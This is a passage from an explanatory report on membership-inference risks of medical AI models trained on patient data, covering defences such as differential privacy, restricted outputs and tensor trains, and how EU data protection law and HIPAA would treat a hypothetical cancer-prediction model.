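Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared accuracy for men, women and three age bands. At the strictest privacy budget, most models were least accurate for patients aged 70 and over. With the X-ray starting point, privacy lowered the AUC by 5.9 percentage points for the worst-performing group and 5.1 points overall. With unlabelled web images, the losses were 15.6 and 12.5 points. The gap between the best and worst age bands widened from 3.9 to 4.4 points with the X-ray starting point, and from 5.0 to 6.2 with the web images.

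A narrow gap can be misleading. The models that started from random weights had the smallest age gap at the strictest privacy budget because they were close to guessing for everyone.

The study had no data on race and did not compare groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only five of the 74 studies examined how privacy affected different groups, mostly by age and sex. It is therefore unclear how private training would affect the groups that Knolle and colleagues found to be at highest risk.

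### Restricting access and answers

TUM reports that the researchers also want strict control over who can use a model. Such control keeps out most outsiders, but an attacker needs only one query, or a few, to test one person's record. A limit of 100 queries a day would slow down an attacker with 10,000 stolen blood tests, who would need more than three months to try them all, but it would not protect a particular patient from someone with an account. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run it without limits.

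Federated learning restricts access to patient data by letting hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, but the finished model can still reveal information about patients. Encryption has a similar gap, since someone must decrypt the model's answer to use it.

Returning only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" hides much of the evidence that a patient's X-ray was in the training data. Most models trained without Patient R's X-ray would still get the diagnosis right, so a correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data, whereas a returned probability of 0.97 is 19 times as likely. Rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% helps much less, because the typical probabilities for Patient R, 0.73 without the X-ray and 0.98 with it, become 70% and 100%, which are still far apart.

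Yes-or-no answers give less protection against an attacker who can combine many of them. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' attack on six patient groups used a model's answers for 100 patients, and yes-or-no answers lowered its success against ordinary logistic regressions only from 91% to 82%. Hiding probabilities also makes a model less useful to doctors. LORIS, for example, gives a score that rises with a patient's chance of responding to immunotherapy. A doctor who saw only "yes" or "no" could not tell a borderline case from a clear one.

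### Tensor trains

In February 2026, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues proposed protecting a trained model by replacing it with an imitation. They ran the original model on 50 of its training patients, or 80 for a neural network, and rounded its outputs to a few values. The strictest version used only two values. They then built the imitation, a tensor train, to reproduce the rounded outputs.

A tensor train calculates its output by multiplying a chain of small matrices, with one matrix for each input and one for the output:

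T(*i*₁, …, *i*ₙ) = G₁(*i*₁) × G₂(*i*₂) × … × Gₙ(*i*ₙ)

Many different sets of matrices give exactly the same predictions. For example, a developer can multiply G₁ by a random matrix R and G₂ by the inverse of R, and the two changes cancel out. Scrambling the whole chain this way ensures that an attacker can learn no more from the matrices than from the model's outputs, but the outputs themselves have no formal protection.

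The table compares the strictest tensor trains against differential privacy. It shows how often the attack's conclusions about the six groups were correct, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the AUC for predicting response to treatment in the largest group, measured on patients who included those in the models' training data.

| Model | Attacker sees yes or no | Attacker sees probabilities | Attacker sees parameters | Predictive AUC |
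|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 91% | 93% | 0.74 |
| Same, ε = 1 | 57% | 58% | 52% | 0.58 |
| Same, ε = 10 | 72% | 78% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Same, as tensor train | 67% | 82% | 51% | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% | 0.77 |
| Same, ε about 10 | 59% | 67% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Same, as tensor train | 58% | 62% | 51% | 0.68 |

For the neural network, the tensor train leaked slightly less through probabilities than the private version and predicted slightly better. This comparison somewhat favours the tensor train, because the private network trained for fewer epochs and lost accuracy even without noise. For logistic regression, differential privacy at ε = 10 predicted better than the tensor train and leaked less through probabilities. The 51% figure for that tensor train's parameters also understates the leakage, because an attacker who knew that it imitated a logistic regression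 could estimate the original weights from its outputs, which raised the figure to 75%.

Tensor trains are attractive to hospitals because an existing model can be converted without retraining. But Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested them only on small models with a handful of clinical inputs, and against attacks on groups rather than individuals. The conversion also occasionally produced a model that did little better than guessing. The method would need separate tests on X-ray networks with millions of parameters.

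### Smaller models and shorter training

Askari and Golnari recommend linear heads or shorter training, which reduced leakage in their chest X-ray audit with little or no loss of accuracy. Knolle and colleagues found that larger models expose more patients, which suggests that a smaller model could also help when a developer trains the whole network.

Shortening training or simplifying the model can lower diagnostic performance. With the BiomedCLIP encoder on CheXpert, cutting training from 30 epochs to five lowered the diagnostic AUC only from 0.734 to 0.725. On NIH ChestX-ray14, the same change lowered it from 0.762 to 0.741. Simplifying the model too much causes a larger drop. With BiomedCLIP on CheXpert, cutting the head from 512 hidden units to eight lowered the AUC from 0.734 to 0.632.

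Askari and Golnari stopped training after a fixed five epochs. A developer who stopped when accuracy on new patients levelled off might stop at a different point, where the model leaks more. A few patients can remain highly exposed even in a small or briefly trained model, so the developer would still need a patient-level audit to check for them.

Training only a small head can also reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that private training of only the head gave better accuracy than private training of the whole network in 10 of 12 comparisons. Askari and Golnari did not test private training, so the two studies together suggest that combining it with small heads is promising, but they do not show how well the combination would withstand an attack.

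### Use in hospitals

Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy tools. Ziller and colleagues made the same observation about medical AI in 2024, and suggested that concern about accuracy was probably a reason. Neither source gives a figure for how many hospitals use them.

Private training also takes more work. For RadImageNet, Ziller and colleagues' best private model needed batches of 3,328 images, compared with 16 for the best ordinary one. Developers have to avoid batch normalisation, a common technique that mixes information from different records, making it impossible to isolate one patient's gradient. They must also choose a value of ε, for which there is no agreed standard.

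Many of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed left out at least one of δ, the method of adding up the privacy loss and the amount of noise. A hospital would need to know all three, and whether each guarantee covers an image or a patient, to tell which of two models advertised as differentially private protects its patients better.

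## How the law treats a model trained on patient data, as of late 2026

In an August commentary, *Nature* described the bargain behind much medical AI, in which developers may use de-identified records because the finished model will not reveal anyone in them. Knolle and colleagues showed that a model can protect most patients and still reveal a few. Such a model may itself be personal data, in which case privacy law would apply to it as well as to the records. In the EU, regulators' current guidance suggests that the law would apply to such a model, however low the privacy risk to the average patient. The main US health privacy rules deal with records and do not mention trained models.

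*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the point of de-identification as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. If a model trained on patient data is itself personal data, a hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it, and the patients keep their rights over it. Otherwise, the hospital can publish the model or send it abroad without regard to data protection law.

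### One model, 100 exposed patients

Suppose a hospital de-identifies blood tests from 10,000 cancer patients and uses them to train a model that predicts whether immunotherapy will work. As in the earlier example of a safe-looking average, the attack has an AUC of 0.98 for 100 patients and 0.50 for the other 9,900. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, an attacker would detect about 46% of the 100 exposed patients and 0.1% of the others, or 0.6% overall.

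Every patient in the data had cancer, so anyone who detects that one of the 100 was included learns that person's diagnosis. The hospital wants to share the model with another hospital in the same city and with a software company abroad, and later publish it.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Cost, time and available technology all count. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice added that the risk of identification is insignificant if identifying the person is prohibited by law or would take a disproportionate effort.

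This test does not fit membership inference well, because the attacker already knows whose blood test it is. The fact that this person was in a dataset of cancer patients clearly relates to an identified person, so the dispute is mostly over whether anyone is reasonably likely to carry out the attack.

The main obstacle is getting the right blood test. The hospital could argue that theft doesn't count under *Breyer* because stealing medical records is illegal. But a laboratory that analysed the samples may hold the same results lawfully. It would still need a legal basis to use them in an attack, so the hospital could make a similar but weaker argument about the laboratory. The laboratory would not have to break in anywhere, and nobody outside it would be likely to notice.

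### The regulators' opinion on AI models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even when the developer never meant the model to reveal it.

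A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not.

Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used. This wording matters most for the cancer model. An average of 0.6% does not reflect the risk to the 100 patients whom the attack detects nearly half the time, and they are data subjects too. On a plain reading, the hospital cannot call the model anonymous just because 99% of its patients are safe.

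This reading involves one inference, because the EDPB does not state outright that a successful membership test makes a model personal data. But it says membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios", cites the attacks by Shokri and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues, and lists it among the attacks developers could test against. There would be little reason to suggest such tests if the results had no bearing on anonymity.

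The EDPB also gives no number for "insignificant". A detection rate of 46% is hard to call insignificant, but it applies only if somebody has the blood test and makes the attempt. An authority could accept that this is very unlikely for a model that only a few employees can use. The EDPB notes that the conclusion may differ between an internal model and a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. The cancer model might therefore count as anonymous while it stays inside the hospital, but not once the hospital publishes it.

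It is up to the hospital to show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at several kinds of evidence:

- whether the developer limited overfitting and used a method such as differential privacy;
- the amount of training data compared with the number of parameters;
- who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that particular attack. An audit reporting a pooled AUC of 0.51 would be weak evidence because it would not measure the risk to the most exposed patients. If the authority cannot confirm that the hospital's measures worked, it can find that the hospital failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has attacked the model.

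Whether the model is anonymous also matters to anyone who receives it. Suppose an authority later finds that the hospital had no legal basis for using the blood tests. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the original breach should not affect it. If the model still contains personal data, the second hospital could face legal problems over 100 patients it has never treated, because authorities should ask whether it checked that the developer had trained the model lawfully.

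Health data raise a further difficulty, which the EDPB mentions but does not analyse. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. By analogy, the hospital could not treat the model as sensitive for only 100 patients, because nobody can remove those patients' contribution from the parameters. However, the ruling was about collecting data, and courts do not have to extend it to a trained model.

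Such an opinion does not directly bind hospitals or national authorities, but the EDPB expects authorities to take "utmost account" of it.

### The same model in different hands

In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case did not involve AI or medicine. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so the people who wrote them could be identified only with additional information kept elsewhere. Some shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, that nobody had told them about the transfer.

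According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation actually prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board's (SRB's) duty to inform people applied before it transferred the data to Deloitte, and the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view, whether or not the data were personal for Deloitte. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

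The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* argues that it also applies under the GDPR, because the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically. That inference is sound, and the EDPB has since followed the ruling in its guidance on the GDPR. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* goes further and suggests that some pseudonymised training data could fall outside the GDPR for a company that cannot re-identify anyone. This inference needs care with medical data, because removing the names from a blood test does not change the values that an attacker would match.

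In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft's approach as "relative", meaning that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what that party can realistically do. The final version will replace regulators' 2014 opinion on anonymisation. Consultation closed on 30 October.

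The relative approach would probably give the following results for the cancer model. These are inferences, because the ruling concerned a different kind of data.

| Who has the model | What else they have | Is the model personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital that trained it | The original records | Very probably |
| Another hospital in the same city | Copies of some of the same blood tests | Probably |
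| A software company abroad | No records of these patients | Probably not, if it has no realistic way of getting any |
| The public | Unknown, but somebody may have the tests | Probably, for anyone who has them |

The training hospital could not escape its obligations by giving the model to a recipient that knows nothing about the patients and letting that recipient pass it on. In a 2023 case against the truck maker Scania over vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that if a company makes data available to others who can identify the people concerned, the data are indirectly personal for the company as well. The same reasoning would apply if the hospital published the model and a local laboratory could test patients against it.

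Limiting who receives the model helps less than it seems to. A hospital can refuse to give its model to laboratories, but a recipient might still obtain blood tests from a laboratory. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, points out a similar problem with genetic data, where keeping a dataset from a person's relatives does not stop someone else from using the relatives' DNA to identify that person.

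The hospital could also argue that the parameters are anonymous because they summarise 10,000 people and relate to none of them. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that information can be anonymous either because nobody can identify the person or because it does not "relate" to an individual. The argument is plausible for the 9,900 patients whose records had no detectable effect on the model's answers, but much less so for the other 100, whose individual records did change those answers. *EDPS v SRB* offers little help here. The comments in that case expressed personal opinions, which the Court considered by their nature closely linked to the people who hold them, and that reasoning does not apply to a neural network's parameters.

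### What may leave a secure environment

Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in February 2025, public bodies will routinely have to decide whether a trained model counts as personal data. The regulation allows researchers and companies to apply for access to EU health records, including for training algorithms. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Users will work on the records inside a secure processing environment, and under Article 73 they may download only non-personal data. The public body that granted access must check each download request.

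If a company trained the cancer model in such an environment, it could take the model away only if the model was non-personal. The regulation sets no separate test for models, so the access body would presumably turn to the GDPR and the EDPB's opinion. It would then face the problem of the 100 patients when deciding whether to release the model. A reviewer can scan a table of results for categories that contain only two or three people, but needs a patient-level audit to tell whether a model's parameters expose anyone. Keeping the model inside the environment and letting outside doctors query it would not avoid the problem, since an attacker needs only the model's answers.

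The regulation also prohibits users from trying to re-identify people and from using the records to raise anyone's insurance premium. The hospital or company could cite these bans under *Breyer* as evidence that an attack is unlikely. But the bans are aimed at those who obtain records through the scheme and would not obviously cover an insurer that downloaded a published model and already had an applicant's blood test.

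### The proposed change to "personal data"

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that, under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person. For the cancer model, this would have written the software company's position into law. It would have done little for the training hospital, which can identify its own patients.

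Regulators objected to the new definition of personal data. In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) supported simpler rules but raised "key concerns". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Most member states agreed, and their negotiators removed the definition from the draft.

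The Council of the EU's April compromise text, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would move parts of Recital 26 from the preamble into the binding text. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the original holder from identifying a person. The cancer model's legal position would stay roughly the same, but the test of reasonably likely means would have a firmer legal basis, and regulators would decide more of the detail.

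The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to have its own in February 2027. The member states and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that, so the existing definition still applies in December 2026.

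The same position could make it easier to train AI on personal data, though accounts of it differ. The campaign group noyb (2026) argues in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. Rudl says the legal basis is still the existing Article 6, including the right to object. Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest would not be enough for the cancer model, because health data also need an exception under Article 9. The April text contained a new exception for AI, but only where sensitive data end up in the training set incidentally, whereas a hospital that trains a cancer model uses health data on purpose.

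### HIPAA's two routes

In the United States, HIPAA protects health information that identifies a person, or could reasonably be used to. It binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle such information for them. Once a provider has de-identified the information by either of the two methods in HIPAA's privacy rule, the rule no longer applies to it.

The first, Safe Harbor, requires the provider to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates and all but the broadest geographic details. The provider must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The second, expert determination, requires a person with suitable statistical training to conclude, and document, that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably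 available information. The law sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

Both de-identification routes apply to health information, and neither mentions trained models. How they apply to the cancer model depends on what the hospital did before training. If it de-identified the blood tests under Safe Harbor, which leaves laboratory values in place, HIPAA no longer protected them when training began. It therefore places few limits on a model built from them, regardless of how many patients the model exposes.

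Safe Harbor's condition about actual knowledge complicates this. A hospital that has run a patient-level audit knows an attacker could confirm that 100 particular people were in its data. A lawyer could reply that this does not identify anybody, because the attacker must start with a named patient's blood test. But if the knowledge did count against the hospital, Safe Harbor would give it a reason not to run the audit. The EDPB's approach encourages testing instead, because a European hospital that has not tested its model will find it harder to show that the model is anonymous.

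If the hospital trained on identifiable records instead, it would have to decide whether the model itself is protected information. Safe Harbor is a poor fit, since a file of parameters contains no names or dates to remove. An expert could assess the risk properly, but the result might depend on the method. The average detection rate of 0.6% could support a finding that the risk is very small, but the results for the most exposed patients probably could not. Under the rule, the expert also has to consider only anticipated recipients, which is narrower than the European test of what anyone might do. The expert could therefore approve sending the model to the company abroad without considering who might get it next, unless the hospital expected the company to pass it on.

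Some medical researchers want the law to deal with models explicitly. In a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* (summarised in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*), Rui Santos and colleagues call for standardised privacy audits and for updates to the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and HIPAA to reflect the risks of large medical models. They think re-identification is unlikely without deliberate intent and substantial additional data. In RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, the radiologist Michail Klontzas recommends that hospitals vet any model for privacy risk before using it on patients.
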